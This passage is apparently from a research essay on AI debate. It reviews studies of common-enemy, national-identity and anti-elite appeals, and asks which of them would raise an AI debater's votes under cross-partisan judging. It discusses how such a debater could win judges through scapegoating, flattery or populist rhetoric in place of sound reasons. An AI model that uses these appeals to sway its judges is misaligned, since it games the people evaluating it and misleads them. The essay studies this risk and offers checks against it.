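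After the conflict stage of the 1949 camp, the researchers set both groups, the Red Devils and the Bulldogs, against an outside camp, and hostility between the two declined. *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation* (Sherif, Harvey and colleagues, 1954) describes this as an expedient for reducing the hostility that the experiment had left behind. The researchers did not set out to test the method against alternatives, so the most famous demonstration of the common-enemy effect is closer to a useful observation than to a controlled result.

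In the 1954 camp at Robbers Cave in Oklahoma, the researchers avoided uniting the groups against a common enemy because doing so "necessarily implies widening the area of conflict". They first tried simple contact between the two groups, the Eagles and the Rattlers, but the boys sat apart at films and threw mashed potatoes at each other over lunch.

The researchers then arranged problems that neither group could solve alone. They cut off the camp's water and blocked the tank, offered a film the boys could get only by pooling their resources, and gave them a stalled truck to start when everyone was hungry and the food was some distance away. Sherif reports in *Superordinate Goals in the Reduction of Intergroup Conflict* that the boys cooperated on these tasks and, after several of them, described the other group less harshly and chose more friends from it.

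The reason for dropping the common enemy applies to debate almost unchanged. In 1949, someone who measured only the peace between the Red Devils and the Bulldogs would have recorded a success, because that measurement left out the boys from the other camp. A cross-group score likewise leaves out the enemy group if none of its members are judges.

### Why hostility might win over a judge

Several mechanisms could connect a shared enemy to a judge's vote, and they predict different things about which appeals will work.

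Fritz Heider, a psychologist, developed *balance theory* in the 1940s and 1950s. It gives each relation between two people a plus sign for liking or a minus sign for disliking. A triangle of three people is balanced, and so fairly stable, if the product of its signs is positive. If a judge J dislikes the enemy E, and the debater D attacks E, then

s(J,E) × s(D,E) = (−) × (−) = +

and the triangle balances only if s(J,D) is also positive, meaning that the judge likes the debater. This is the reasoning behind the proverb that the enemy of my enemy is my friend. It can operate in each camp separately, so the debater can gain from it even if left and right go on detesting each other.

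Under Heider's theory, a common enemy can also make a judge more suspicious of the rival camp. Suppose a right-wing judge dislikes both the left and the foreign state, and the left dislikes the state too. The triangle then has three minus signs and is unbalanced. The judge can restore balance either by warming to the left or by deciding that the left is secretly on the state's side, since either change leaves two minus signs and one plus. People who already strongly dislike their rivals may find the second option easier.

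Another possible mechanism is *shared fate*, the sense that whatever happens to the group happens to all its members. Weisel and Zultan tested this with games played for real money. In the basic game, each member of a three-person group chooses whether to keep some money or contribute it for the group's benefit. The conflict version has two such groups, and each contribution also costs the other group money. A player's incentives toward their own group are the same in both games. In an earlier experiment by Bornstein and Ben-Yossef, 27.2% of players contributed in the basic game and 54.7% in the conflict version.

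Weisel and Zultan suspected that this result depended on the instructions, in which players read that their payoff came from comparing the two groups' total contributions. They kept the payoffs the same but rewrote the instructions to explain how contributions would raise or lower each player's own payoff. With the usual instructions, conflict raised contributions only slightly overall, but it raised them from 33% to 55% among people who tended to care about others' payoffs. With the individual instructions, conflict lowered contributions from 61% to 31%. The same enemy could therefore increase or decrease cooperation, depending on whether people thought it threatened their group or them individually.

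In another experiment, half the groups chatted online before deciding, and independent readers rated the reasons for contributing that they discussed. Groups that talked more about helping their own members contributed more. Groups that talked about defending the whole group also contributed more when the instructions presented the threat as one to the whole group. Talk of harming or competing with the other group was not associated with higher contributions.

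This is mildly good news for debate. If shared danger matters more than malice, a debater who wants to exploit it has to say what the danger is, perhaps that the foreign state could cut off part of the food supply. The opponent can then challenge that claim by asking how much of the harvest is at stake. But the evidence is about contributions in a game, and it may not apply to a judge, who gives up nothing by voting for a farmland ban.

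Reactions to real attacks are closer to a judge's position because they involve support for a speaker or a policy. Weisel and Zultan discuss the "rally around the flag" effect, in which people who see their country under attack support political incumbents and military action more. They also cite a finding that people with personal ties to victims of the 11 September 2001 attacks tended to support the president less. This fits their account of group and individual threat, but they acknowledge that such evidence is correlational and has other possible explanations. For example, the bereaved may have blamed the government.

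A third mechanism, bonding over a shared dislike of someone, does not require danger. Bosson and colleagues studied it in *Interpersonal Chemistry Through Negativity* (2006). In two of their studies, people remembered sharing more negative than positive attitudes about others with their close friends. In a later experiment, participants formed opinions of a character in a recorded conversation, then learned that a stranger shared either something they liked about him or something they disliked. The shared dislike made participants feel closer to the stranger than the shared liking did, but only when they held the opinion weakly.

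The participants gained nothing by bonding with the stranger, and the character had done them no harm. This suggests that a debater could win some goodwill with a passing sneer at an outsider, even from a judge who had barely thought about the outsider before. But feeling closer to a stranger doesn't mean accepting the stranger's view on land sales. The opponent can also attack the outsider. Someone arguing against the ban might say, "I trust that government no more than you do, which is why I want officials to examine every sale." If both debaters attack the same enemy, both can win the judge's sympathy, and the relevant reasons may decide the debate. The appeal should help most when the opponent has to defend the outsider's interests, because the opponent then can't join the attack without undermining their own case.

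### Punishing someone who did nothing

A shared enemy can be guilty of something, whereas a *scapegoat* is a person or group that others punish for harm someone else did. *Shifting Punishment onto Minorities* (Bauer, Cahlíková and colleagues, 2023) tested for scapegoating in Slovakia, where the Roma are a disadvantaged ethnic minority. Participants from the majority could punish an uninvolved bystander. The researchers varied whether someone had first harmed a member of the participants' own group, and whether the bystander belonged to the majority or was Roma.

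The researchers found no evidence that participants treated Roma bystanders worse when nobody had been harmed. But after a member of the majority was harmed, participants punished bystanders more than twice as much if they were Roma. The bystanders were innocent in both cases, so no relevant reason could justify the difference.

The result with no prior harm is more troubling for anyone who wants to screen a panel of judges. A test in calm conditions could have suggested that these people had no bias against the Roma, but the bias would have appeared once they had something to be angry about. A debater can provoke that anger by describing a real injury to people like the judges, such as families priced out of their villages, and then blame a group that had nothing to do with it.

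Bauer and colleagues did not divide the majority into political camps, so their experiment cannot show that left and right would shift punishment equally. It also measured what people did after an injury when no speaker was trying to influence them. Still, it comes closer than the camp studies or the contribution games to showing the kind of harm to an absent party that a cross-group score could miss.

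### When an enemy divided the parties

The most direct test with rival partisans did not find that a common enemy united them. *An Online experiment during the 2020 US–Iran crisis* (Jahani, Gallagher and colleagues, 2022) randomly assigned 1,670 US Republicans and Democrats to read one of three news articles between October 2019 and January 2020. One article described Russia, Iran and China conspiring to attack American military and political interests. Another described Fourth of July celebrations, to remind readers of their national identity. The third, for comparison, was about early human drawings found in South Africa. The researchers chose the three from 43 Reuters articles, because both parties trust Reuters about equally, and tested them beforehand on members of both parties.

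Each participant then estimated what percentage of immigrants between 2011 and 2015 had a college education, with extra pay for accuracy. Next they saw an estimate supposedly from a member of the opposing party. It actually came from a bot, which always answered about 50 percentage points away from the participant's own estimate. Participants could then revise their estimates. The researchers treated how far participants moved toward the bot's answer as a sign of their willingness to learn from the other party.

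Neither article made a significant difference among Democrats. Republicans who had read about the common enemy moved significantly less toward the supposed Democrat than those who had read about the drawings (p < 0.01). The Fourth of July article did not produce this backlash.

A questionnaire at the end suggested why. After reading about the enemy, Republicans identified more strongly as American but no more strongly with Democrats, while Democrats identified less strongly as American. Jahani and colleagues suggest that many Republicans may have seen Democrats as sympathetic to the enemy, or at least as not fully part of the nation under threat. That would balance Heider's triangle by putting Democrats on the enemy's side. They also cite a 2014 Pew survey in which 36% of Republicans and 27% of Democrats saw the other party as a threat to the nation's well-being.

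During the experiment, on 3 January 2020, American forces killed Qassim Suleimani, a powerful Iranian general, and many people feared a war. Jahani and colleagues used the killing as a natural experiment, comparing Republicans who took part before and after it. The later participants moved even less toward the bot, whichever article they had read (p < 0.01).

This second result fits the first but is weaker evidence. Participants were not randomly assigned to take part before or after the Iran crisis. The Senate's impeachment trial of Donald Trump also began that January, and could by itself have worsened Republicans' views of Democrats. Jahani and colleagues point out that how the media covered the crisis may also have mattered.

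They also report that strong partisanship exacerbated the effect among Republicans, because the tenth with the strongest preference for their own party moved less toward the bot than the rest. But that comparison combines all three articles, so it shows that strong Republicans were less open to a Democrat's estimate in general, not that the enemy article affected them more. A significant result among Republicans and a non-significant one among Democrats also doesn't establish by itself that the parties reacted differently.

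Participants who moved toward the bot's answer also did not necessarily improve their own, because the bot's answer depended on their first guess and not on the truth. Someone who ignored an estimate 50 points from their own might have been sensible. The random assignment shows that the enemy article changed how Republicans responded, but not that their final answers were worse.

The experiment's main limit as evidence about AI debate is that participants read about an enemy and then heard from a rival partisan on an unrelated subject. In the farmland debate, the debater belongs to no party and both names the enemy and asks for the judge's vote, and the enemy has some connection with the question. A Republican judge who trusts Democrats less after hearing about a foreign threat may still trust the debater more for warning of it. As long as the judges vote separately, the growing hostility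 between the camps would not lower the debater's score.

Even so, Jahani and colleagues give a good reason not to assume that an attack on an outsider affects both camps alike. Suppose the line about people who have never wished the country well moves the right by +0.9 but the left by only +0.2, because it reminds the left of years of being called unpatriotic. The average is 0.55, which still beats the 0.5 from sound reasons, but the lowest-camp score is 0.2, so the appeal loses. A common-enemy appeal can become partisan when one camp associates the enemy with the other, even if the debater never mentions either party.

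### Which enemies do the parties share?

China is one common enemy a debater could invoke before an American panel. In March 2025, 77% of American adults had an unfavourable view of China, according to Pew Research Center's *Negative Views of China Have Softened Slightly Among Americans*. Roughly half the public supports each party, so a majority that large must include most people on both sides.

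Disliking a country is milder than regarding it as an enemy, however, and only 33% of adults called China an enemy, down from 42% a year earlier. Republicans were more likely to do so than Democrats. In *Republican Opinion Shifts on Russia-Ukraine War* (2025), Pew found that about half of Americans called Russia an enemy, but Democrats were much more likely to do so than Republicans, whose view of Russia had softened considerably in a year. These opinions can change quickly and may have shifted again since.

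Under a lowest-camp score, a target that both parties moderately dislike may help a debater more than one that a single party hates. China and Russia are plausible but imperfect targets, because each is unpopular in both parties but one party is less inclined than the other to see it as an enemy.

Groups inside the country may be harder to use as common enemies. Jahani and colleagues cite a 2016 election study in which 68.9% of Republicans but 21.9% of Democrats wanted less immigration. The question was about policy, and people can want less immigration without disliking immigrants. But given the 47-point gap, an attack on immigrants would probably be a partisan appeal, which gets little credit under a cross-group score.

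## Appeals to a shared national identity

A debater that can't find an enemy both parties dislike equally could use a *common in-group appeal*, an argument that wins agreement without naming an enemy, by addressing all camps as members of one larger group, such as the nation. In the farmland debate, it might close with "Left or right, we are one people, and this land is ours." The debater hasn't accused the foreign buyers of anything, so the opponent has no accusation to rebut.

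An appeal to a shared national identity still excludes people, because land that is "ours" is not somebody else's. The debater says who belongs, and the judges can infer who doesn't, whereas in a common-enemy appeal the debater tells them whom to oppose.

### Turning rivals into compatriots

In the 1990s, the American social psychologists Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio developed the *common in-group identity model* to explain how a larger group can reduce hostility between smaller ones. The model starts from people's tendency to favour their own group. In Good Authority's *Will Trump's Fourth of July speech soften or sharpen Americans' partisan divisions?*, the political scientist Matthew Levendusky explains that a Democrat normally thinks of Republicans as a disliked out-group, but may start to see them as fellow Americans if something brings the nation to mind. This change is called *recategorisation*.

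Once Republicans count as fellow group members, the Democrat trusts them a little more and judges their motives more kindly, as the Democrat already does with the rest of the group. This doesn't require the Democrat to learn anything new about Republicans, agree with them on any policy, or stop favouring fellow group members.

Some people resist recategorisation because it seems to ask them to forget a group they care about. In the *dual-identity* version of the model, they keep both identities and see the two parties as distinct groups within one nation. *No Additional Evidence that Proximity to the July 4th Holiday Affects Affective Polarization* (Brandt and Turner-Zwinkels, 2020) cites Hornsey and Hogg's argument that stressing the larger group while ignoring the smaller ones can make people feel their identity is threatened, which sustains the bias. A debater using the dual-identity approach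 might say, "You will go on voting left and right for the rest of your lives, but the same fields feed all of you."

Stone and Crisp (2007), in *Superordinate and Subgroup Identification as Predictors of Intergroup Evaluation in Common Ingroup Contexts*, found that people who identified more with their subgroup tended to be more biased against the other subgroup, while people who identified more with the larger group tended to be less biased. These are correlations, so they don't show what happens when a speaker tries to strengthen either identity.

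### Reminding partisans that they are Americans

In *Americans, Not Partisans*, Levendusky (2018) tried to strengthen national identity directly. In his first experiment, survey participants randomly assigned to a reminder of their American identity rated the opposing party about 5 degrees warmer, on a 100-degree scale, than participants who got no reminder. As the reminder in the second experiment, he only asked participants to describe why they were proud to be American, and in the third he only asked a set of questions about how American they felt. Both reminders produced smaller but still significant increases in warmth.

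The reminder also made Republicans, but not Democrats, warmer toward President Obama. Levendusky took this as a sign that the reminder improved feelings toward political opponents specifically, rather than toward everyone. It increased the good opinions participants expressed of the other party without reducing the bad ones.

He then looked for the same effect outside an experiment, around the Fourth of July. In a 2008 election survey of about 6,000 people, chance determined the day of each interview. People interviewed closer to the holiday rated the opposing party's presidential candidate 1.72 to 3.63 points higher out of 100, depending on how many days he counted as close. Their ratings of their own party's candidate did not change.

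Brandt and Turner-Zwinkels looked for the effect again in 2019 and did not find it. They surveyed the same people every two weeks, asking how willing they were to be friends with people from the other party, and analysed nine rounds of answers from 363 of them. Willingness did not change significantly on the holiday, in the days around it or in the following weeks.

Brandt and Turner-Zwinkels's study was a fairly weak test of a small effect. At the conventional threshold for statistical significance, it had an 84% chance of detecting an effect the size of Levendusky's largest, but only a 29% chance of detecting one the size of his smallest. Under the stricter threshold they had preregistered, the chances were 68% and 10%. Even so, their estimates for the days immediately around the holiday were inconsistent with Levendusky's largest effect.

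Brandt and Turner-Zwinkels also asked about friendship with ordinary voters, whereas the earlier study used ratings of candidates. The holiday itself may have changed too. In the summer of 2008, both presidential candidates were promising to work with the other party, while in 2019 Donald Trump marked the day with a military-style parade that they call polarizing. Any of these differences could explain the result, or the effect in 2008 may have been small or nonexistent.

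The best evidence comes from a much larger experiment, the Strengthening Democracy Challenge, reported in *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues, 2024). The team collected 252 ideas from researchers and activists and tested 25 of them on 32,059 Democrats and Republicans. To measure partisan animosity, they asked participants how they felt about the other party and let them share real money with one of its members. On a 100-point scale, the average treatment reduced animosity by 5.0 points and the best one by 10.5.

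The treatment that used national identity produced the third-largest reduction. Participants read that democracy had been crucial to America's success, and that Democrats and Republicans share a national identity that includes supporting democracy and rejecting violence. Voelkel, Stagnaro and colleagues (2022) put the effect at 0.46 standard deviations, or roughly 9 points, in an earlier draft, *Megastudy Identifying Successful Interventions to Strengthen Americans' Democratic Attitudes*.

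The second-largest reduction also came from an appeal to a shared identity. Participants in that condition read that most Democrats and Republicans belong to an "exhausted majority" that rejects polarisation, and that news media create polarisation to attract a bigger audience. The text gave them both a larger group to belong to and someone to blame, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

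These effects may not last. *Why Depolarization is Hard* (2025), a meta-analysis of 77 treatments from 25 published studies, found an average reduction of 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, which faded within two weeks. Voelkel and colleagues had somewhat better results. Six of the ten treatments they retested still reduced animosity after about two weeks. But the effect, as with a common enemy, would only have to last until the judges voted.

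A reminder of shared nationality may also improve judgment. Voelkel and colleagues found that treatments that reduced partisan animosity also tended to reduce bias about politicised facts, such as whether the other party's president had lawfully won his election. A left-wing debate judge who thinks of the right as compatriots might therefore weigh evidence that usually comes from right-wing sources more fairly. However, the pattern holds across the 25 treatments as a group and doesn't establish what the national-identity message did by itself. It also concerns facts that divide the parties, so the reminder might not help judges assess a fact that favours foreigners over both parties.

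None of these experiments measured whether people accept a policy because a speaker has reminded them that they are Americans. Judges could feel warmer toward each other and still not change their minds about farmland. To affect the verdict, the appeal would probably have to draw on the distinction between compatriots and outsiders. If judges favour compatriots, and the farmland ban seems to help them at outsiders' expense, then reminding judges of their nationality should help the debater who supports the ban. The reminder should matter less in the debate over speed cameras, where the drivers and the schoolchildren are all compatriots.

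### The cost at the boundary

After Germany reunified in 1990, East and West Germans were citizens of the same state, but many still thought of each other as different peoples. In *Is There any Scapegoat Around?* (2001), Kessler and Mummendey surveyed the same group of East Germans three times, with West Germans for comparison, to find out whether a shared German identity would reduce conflict or create it elsewhere.

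They found that thinking in terms of East and West increased conflict between East and West Germans, while thinking of oneself as German increased conflict with people who aren't German. They also suggested that the causes of the first conflict could contribute to the second. For example, an East German who feels cheated of the prosperity that reunification promised might blame West Germans when thinking as an East German, and foreigners when thinking as a German.

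The study didn't randomly assign people's sense of being German, so it doesn't prove that this identity caused the conflict. Repeated surveys can help establish which came first, but a bad labour market or a nationalist election campaign could have strengthened both. Still, measuring only the peace between the two rival groups would have missed the conflict with outsiders, as it would have at Sherif's 1949 summer camp.

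Researchers have reported something similar in the United States. *Can Democrats and Republicans like each other?* (2024) cites Wojcieszak and Garrett's 2018 work for the claim that strengthening national identity may worsen attitudes toward immigrants by making the line between members and outsiders more noticeable. The farmland debate carries the same risk, since a debater who says only "we are one people" expresses no hostility but may still prompt it in the judges.

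A shared identity can also disadvantage some of the people it includes. In *Understanding how common ingroup identity undermines collective action among disadvantaged-group members*, Ufkes, Calcagno and colleagues report two experiments with Black and Latino participants. Participants were less willing to take collective action when a common US identity was prominent in their minds than when their separate ethnic or racial identities were. Dovidio and Gaertner, who helped develop the model, likewise warn with colleagues in *Included but invisible?* that emphasising what groups have in common can hinder efforts to address inequality between them, whether or not anyone intends this.

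Suppose that past laws kept members of a minority from owning land, and that some of their farmers now depend on foreign investors because local banks won't lend to them. A few judges in each camp belong to this minority. Reminding these judges that everyone is one people might make them less inclined to insist on an exemption. This is an extrapolation, because Ufkes and colleagues measured willingness to act together, not verdicts. If it holds, having a group's members on the panel doesn't guarantee that they will defend its interests.

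### Whose nation is it?

The judges may also disagree about what the nation is. *In-group projection*, a concept that Amélie Mummendey and Michael Wenzel developed in the late 1990s, is the tendency to treat one's own subgroup as the model for the larger group. Suppose right-wing judges think that a true citizen respects tradition, and left-wing judges think that a true citizen stands up to authority. Each camp would hold its rivals to a national standard based on what it likes about itself, and find that they fall short. An appeal to national identity would then remind both camps of this failure and give them another thing to fight over, even though it was meant to unite them.

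American parties differ in how they define the nation. *Can Democrats and Republicans like each other?* cites the following figures from Connaughton (2021) for the share of each party that considers a given characteristic important to being "truly American".

| Characteristic | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking English | 89% | 65% |
| Sharing US customs and traditions | 86% | 59% |
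| Being Christian | 48% | 25% |
| Being born in the US | 46% | 25% |

The gaps between the parties are large, but majorities of both consider language and customs important, and neither has a majority that says the same of religion or birthplace. An appeal to a Christian nation would probably fail with most of the left and perhaps half of the right. "They don't even speak our language" might be more acceptable to both, although it has nothing to do with who should own a field. People can think citizens should speak English without disliking those who don't, so the survey can only suggest which appeals a debater might try.

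The study that cites these figures also tested whether people's definition of a true American matters, using an online survey of 1,272 Democrats and Republicans around the 2020 election. People who identified more strongly as American liked the other party slightly more (a correlation of 0.20), but the relationship depended on whether they thought true Americans had to be Christian, English-speaking and born in the country. For people whose definition was one standard deviation less restrictive than average, each additional standard deviation of American identity went with 0.22 more liking for the other party. For people whose definition was one standard deviation more restrictive than average, the reported coefficients imply a slope of about −0.06, which is close to zero.

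A strong national identity seems to go with liking one's rivals only if one's idea of the nation includes them. This interaction did not differ significantly between the parties when the outcome was liking. But the survey was observational, and generally tolerant people might both define the nation broadly and like their opponents more.

For a related reason, Rutchick and Eccleston (2010) doubted that American identity could unite the parties. In Brandt and Turner-Zwinkels' summary of their argument, Democrats and Republicans appear to differ on what that identity means, which may make it less able to bring them together harmoniously. The perception of a difference could be enough to cause trouble, even if the real difference is small. A judge who believes that the other camp means something sinister by "patriotism" may become more suspicious on hearing the word.

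The experimental evidence of a backfire is clearer for gender than for nationality. In *When Common Identities Decrease Trust*, Klar (2019) tested whether being women unites Democrats and Republicans. She asked 3,000 American women how well the word "feminist" described them, on a scale from 1 (extremely well) to 5 (not at all). Democrats averaged 2.47 and Republicans 3.8, and women in both parties guessed accurately how the other side felt.

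Klar then ran an experiment in which women read about a fictitious man or woman from their own party or the other one. When this person supported an issue that brought gender to mind, participants rated women from the opposing party worse than men from that party. They did not do so when the issue had nothing to do with gender. Klar concludes that a common identity needs a common meaning, and that drawing attention to an identity that lacks one makes division worse.

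American partisans probably agree more about what their nationality means than Klar's participants do about what womanhood means, at least if feminism is a fair measure of the latter. The national-identity message in the Strengthening Democracy Challenge also defined that nationality by support for democracy and opposition to violence, which most people in both parties could accept. That may be part of why it worked so well, as we would expect from Klar's condition. We would also expect a message that defined the nation by its churches or its protest movements to do worse, but the experiment did not include one.

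### A speaker from neither camp

Klar's participants were evaluating a member of the rival party, whereas an AI debater has no party, which could matter considerably. In an experiment in *Responses to Endorsement of Commonality by Ingroup and Outgroup Members* (Gómez, Dovidio and colleagues, 2013), Spaniards learned that some people thought of both Spaniards and Eastern European immigrants as Europeans. Participants became more positive toward the immigrants when fellow Spaniards held this view. When immigrants held it, participants were less positive than when the same information came from a neutral source.

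A common identity therefore seems to be less welcome when the out-group proposes it. A right-wing voter who hears a left-wing politician say "we are all one country" may suspect a trick. A debater without a party should avoid some of that suspicion, and could use the same sentence more effectively than most politicians. But if judges think of the farmland ban as a right-wing cause, a debater arguing for it may start to sound right-wing to the left camp. Some judges might also find it absurd for a machine to say "we" and "our land". Gómez and colleagues studied human groups, so their results can't settle how people would respond to a machine saying this.

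In-group projection doesn't need a partisan speaker, since judges can bring their own idea of the nation to the debate. But it mainly affects what the camps think of each other, which the cross-group score doesn't measure. It might even help the debater, because each judge supplies a version of the nation that suits them and agrees with the debater about it. "Our way of life" could make a left-wing judge think of village markets and public footpaths, and a right-wing judge think of churches and family farms.

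A cross-group score should discourage a debater from defining the nation in a way that one camp rejects. *How political are national identities?* (Mader, 2018) cites research by Huddy and Khatib, who found that Americans' sense of belonging to their nation was unrelated to party or ideology, while uncritical loyalty to it was more popular among conservatives. A score based on the camp that gives the lowest rating should therefore favour "this land is ours" over "good citizens don't question their country when it defends its soil", even on a panel that is mostly right-wing.

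American identity may be less evenly spread between the parties than it was when Huddy and Khatib collected their data in the 1990s and early 2000s. In the 2020 online survey, Republicans identified as American considerably more strongly than Democrats did. The two studies used different samples and questions, so this doesn't prove that anything changed. If the partisan difference is real, even a vague national appeal might move the right more than the left, and its lowest-camp score would depend on how the left responded. In the experiment by Jahani and colleagues, the Fourth of July article did not produce the Republican backlash that the common-enemy article did.

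### When "our land" is a reason

In the farmland debate, "our land" can stand for a relevant argument. A legislature answers to the people who live in the country, so it can reasonably give their food supply more weight than a foreign investor's profits. The phrase could also refer to a problem with enforcement, since local courts may struggle to reach the foreign owners of a company that poisons a river. The opponent can answer that the land stays in the country, so a court could seize it wherever the owners live. Evidence could help to settle that disagreement.

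But calling the fields "ours" can also hide the fact that they belong to farmers, not to the judges. Some of those farmers want to sell, and a ban would limit what they can do with their own property. A debater who uses the phrase invites every judge to feel like an owner and makes it easy to forget that the farmers are compatriots too.

One way to check whether an appeal to national identity is a real argument or flattery is to remove the pronoun. "This land is ours, so foreign companies shouldn't buy it" becomes "This land is in this country, so foreign companies shouldn't buy it," and the conclusion now needs another premise. "Ours" was shorthand for a real argument if the debater can provide that premise, perhaps about military bases or emergency food supplies, but it was flattery if the debater can only repeat that we are one people.

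Another check is to replace the foreign buyer with a domestic one. Suppose the debater complains that foreign companies raise land prices and leave farmhouses empty. A pension fund from the country's capital could do both. Judges who would sell to the pension fund but not to the foreign companies either have another objection to those companies or are responding to the word "foreign".

The hardest cases involve people for whom the line between citizens and foreigners is a poor guide. One bidder for a field might be a citizen who has lived abroad for thirty years, has never seen the field and plans to rent it to whoever pays most. The other might be a foreign national who has farmed next door for twenty years and whose company the ban would cover. If the judges care about the soil and the village, the neighbour looks like the better owner, and the phrase "our land" would lead them to favour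 the wrong bidder. If they care about security, the answer is less obvious, because the neighbour may have parents in the foreign state, and its government could threaten them to get what it wants from her. That would be a reason for caution, but the debater would have to argue for it.

The ban's opponent can also appeal to the nation, for example by saying "In a free country, farmers decide who buys their farms." This flatters the judges as citizens just as much as "this land is ours" does, and it also contains a relevant reason, the owners' freedom to sell. Two patriotic closing speeches might largely cancel each other out. The ban's supporter probably has the easier task, because the ban itself separates compatriots from foreigners, while the opponent has to persuade judges who are thinking about that distinction to let foreigners buy farms.

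## Appeals against elites

An *anti-elite appeal* sets ordinary people against a powerful minority that the debater calls corrupt or self-serving. Either side of the farmland debate can use it. The ban's supporter might say, "They are selling your countryside to their friends," and the opponent might answer, "Now they want to decide who may buy your own farm." The opponent can make this appeal without arguing about who counts as a compatriot, because judges distrust some of their compatriots too.

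Each sentence gives the judges an enemy and a larger group to belong to, both inside the country. The debater therefore doesn't need a foreign state that both camps dislike or a definition of the nation that both accept.

### Populism and fair criticism of the powerful

*Anti-elite sentiment* is a general distrust or dislike of people who hold power. *Populism* adds the belief that ordinary people are good. Most political scientists now use Cas Mudde's 2004 definition, which Neuner (2025) quotes in *Can (Thin) Populism be Manipulated without Manipulating Host Ideology?* It defines populism as the view that society is divided into "'the pure people' versus 'the corrupt elite'" and that politics should carry out the general will of the people. Someone who thinks voters are as crooked as their leaders is anti-elite but not a populist.

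Mudde called populism a "thin" ideology because it has no programme for issues such as taxes or hospitals. Politicians therefore attach it to a *host ideology* that does. On the right this is often nativism, the view that foreign people and ideas threaten the nation, and on the left it is often redistribution. The host ideology is the part that divides the camps, so a debater who has to win both could leave it out and keep the praise for ordinary people and the attack on elites.

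Criticism of the powerful can also be a relevant reason. Suppose that the minister who reviews farmland sales owns shares in one of the foreign companies, and that a public register lists the shares. Judges who know this should trust his assurances about the sales less. The criticism names a person and something he did, so the opponent can check the register and rebut the claim if it is false. A debater who makes an anti-elite appeal treats the minister's position as proof of his guilt and needs no evidence like the register.

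A judge who already thinks ministers are corrupt will believe the evidence about the shares too readily, and may also believe the accusation when there are no shares.

### A dimension that crosses party lines

Under a lowest-camp score, the most useful disposition to exploit is one about equally strong in both camps. Uscinski, Enders and colleagues argue in *American Politics in Two Dimensions* (2021) that Americans have such a disposition, which they call an anti-establishment orientation. They surveyed 2,000 adults in the summer of 2019 and another 2,023 in March 2020.

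Participants rated how much they agreed with eight statements. Four measured conspiracy thinking, for example that voters don't know who really runs the country. Three measured populism, for example that the opinion of ordinary people is worth more than that of experts and politicians. The last called politics a battle between good and evil. Participants also reported their party, their ideology and how warmly they felt toward each party.

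They then ran a factor analysis, a method that looks for a few underlying dimensions to explain why certain answers tend to go together. It found a left-right dimension, made up of party, ideology and feelings about the parties, and an anti-establishment dimension, made up of the eight statements. When the researchers allowed the two dimensions to correlate, the correlation was only 0.066, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. How right-wing someone was barely predicted how much that person distrusted the establishment.

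If both camps distrust elites about equally, an appeal that moves judges in proportion to that distrust should move both camps about equally. A debater using it would then score almost as well under the lowest camp's score as under the pooled average.

The surveys also show that anti-establishment views predicted warmer feelings toward politicians on opposite sides. Participants rated Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Joe Biden from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). With other variables held at their averages, going from the lowest to the highest anti-establishment score raised Trump's predicted rating from 35 to 50 and Sanders's from 44 to 55. Biden's did not change significantly. Unlike Biden, Trump and Sanders had both campaigned against the establishment. Left-right orientation still predicted all three ratings more strongly. These are correlations, so the surveys can't establish that the rhetoric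 produced the support.

Some of the statements may not be signs of bias. Many political scientists would agree that a few people will always run things, even in a democracy. Four of the eight statements are also about conspiracies, a narrower subject than elites. Uscinski and colleagues reran their analyses with only the populism statements and the one about good and evil, and the main results held.

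They also found more anti-establishment feeling among people with lower incomes, less education or minority backgrounds, and they list legitimate dissatisfaction among its possible sources. People who score lowest on the anti-establishment scale may believe whatever officials tell them and overlook real corruption, so some distrust is warranted.

The near-zero correlation may also not last. Uscinski and colleagues think a politician can "pull" anti-establishment voters toward one party with enough inflammatory rhetoric, although they call their evidence only suggestive. If distrust of the establishment became concentrated in one party, an anti-elite appeal would become partisan.

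More recent data suggest that such ties can also loosen. The Institute for the Study of Modern Authoritarianism surveyed Americans' populist attitudes just before the 2024 election and again in June 2026. Craig (2026), introducing an interview with the survey's designer, reports that Trump's hardcore populist base had shrunk by about a third. Those voters might have given up their populist views, or kept them and left Trump. If they left Trump but stayed populist, a debater could more easily appeal to distrust of elites in both camps.

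### Blaming politicians and blaming immigrants

A disposition that both camps share helps a debater only if appealing to it changes minds. Bos, Schemer and colleagues tested this in early 2017 with about 7,300 people in 14 European countries and Israel (*The effects of populism as a social identity frame on persuasion*, 2020). Everyone read an invented online news item in which a fictional foundation, FutureNow, predicted that people in their country would soon be able to afford less.

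Each participant read one of four versions, chosen at random. The neutral version gave only facts and arguments. The second described the nation's people as victims and blamed politicians. The third blamed immigrants for taking resources from hard-working natives. The fourth blamed both groups and added that politicians looked after migrants instead of their own people.

The researchers measured persuasion by asking participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that the economy would decline and that policy had to change to protect purchasing power. They measured mobilisation by asking how willing participants were to share the article, talk about it with a friend or sign a petition supporting the foundation.

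Blaming politicians raised agreement by 0.079 points, a small but statistically significant effect, and had no significant overall effect on willingness to act. Blaming immigrants lowered agreement by 0.118 points and willingness to act by about twice as much. The article that blamed both groups did no better than the ones that blamed a single group.

Readers may have found it far-fetched to blame immigrants for a fall in purchasing power, and argued against the article in their heads. Or they may have agreed but been embarrassed to admit it. The difference would matter on a debate panel, because embarrassment should fade if the judges vote in secret. The loss of agreement did not depend on where readers placed themselves between left and right, so a cross-group score would discourage this attack simply because it failed to persuade.

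Politicians were the safer target, but blaming them gained very little. An increase of 0.079 points is about 0.06 standard deviations. Multiplying by π/√3, a common rough conversion, gives a shift of about 0.1 in log-odds, which would move an evenly split camp from 50% to 52.6%. The sound reasons in the farmland example added 0.5. On these figures, an anti-elite line would be less persuasive than a decent argument about military bases, though a debater could use both.

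The figure is also an average across countries, and the estimated effect of blaming politicians on agreement ranged from −0.195 in Germany, where it could easily have been due to chance, to +0.228 in Spain. Reading one news item once is also a poor approximation of hearing a trained debater, since training that rewards votes can push language models toward populist rhetoric and toward its most effective form.

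Hameleers et al. used a larger set of articles from the same project, in 16 countries, to test which parts of the message mattered. They measured only willingness to act. Articles made readers more willing to act only when they both praised ordinary people and blamed politicians. Also blaming the very rich did not increase the effect.

Blaming politicians made people more willing to act only in countries where unemployment was average or higher, and it worked better where left-wing populist parties were strong. This may be because the accusation has to fit something readers have noticed. In a debate, an attack on politicians may therefore do well before a panel from a depressed region and fail before one from a prosperous region, even if both panels include the same two camps.

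### When the rhetoric puts people off

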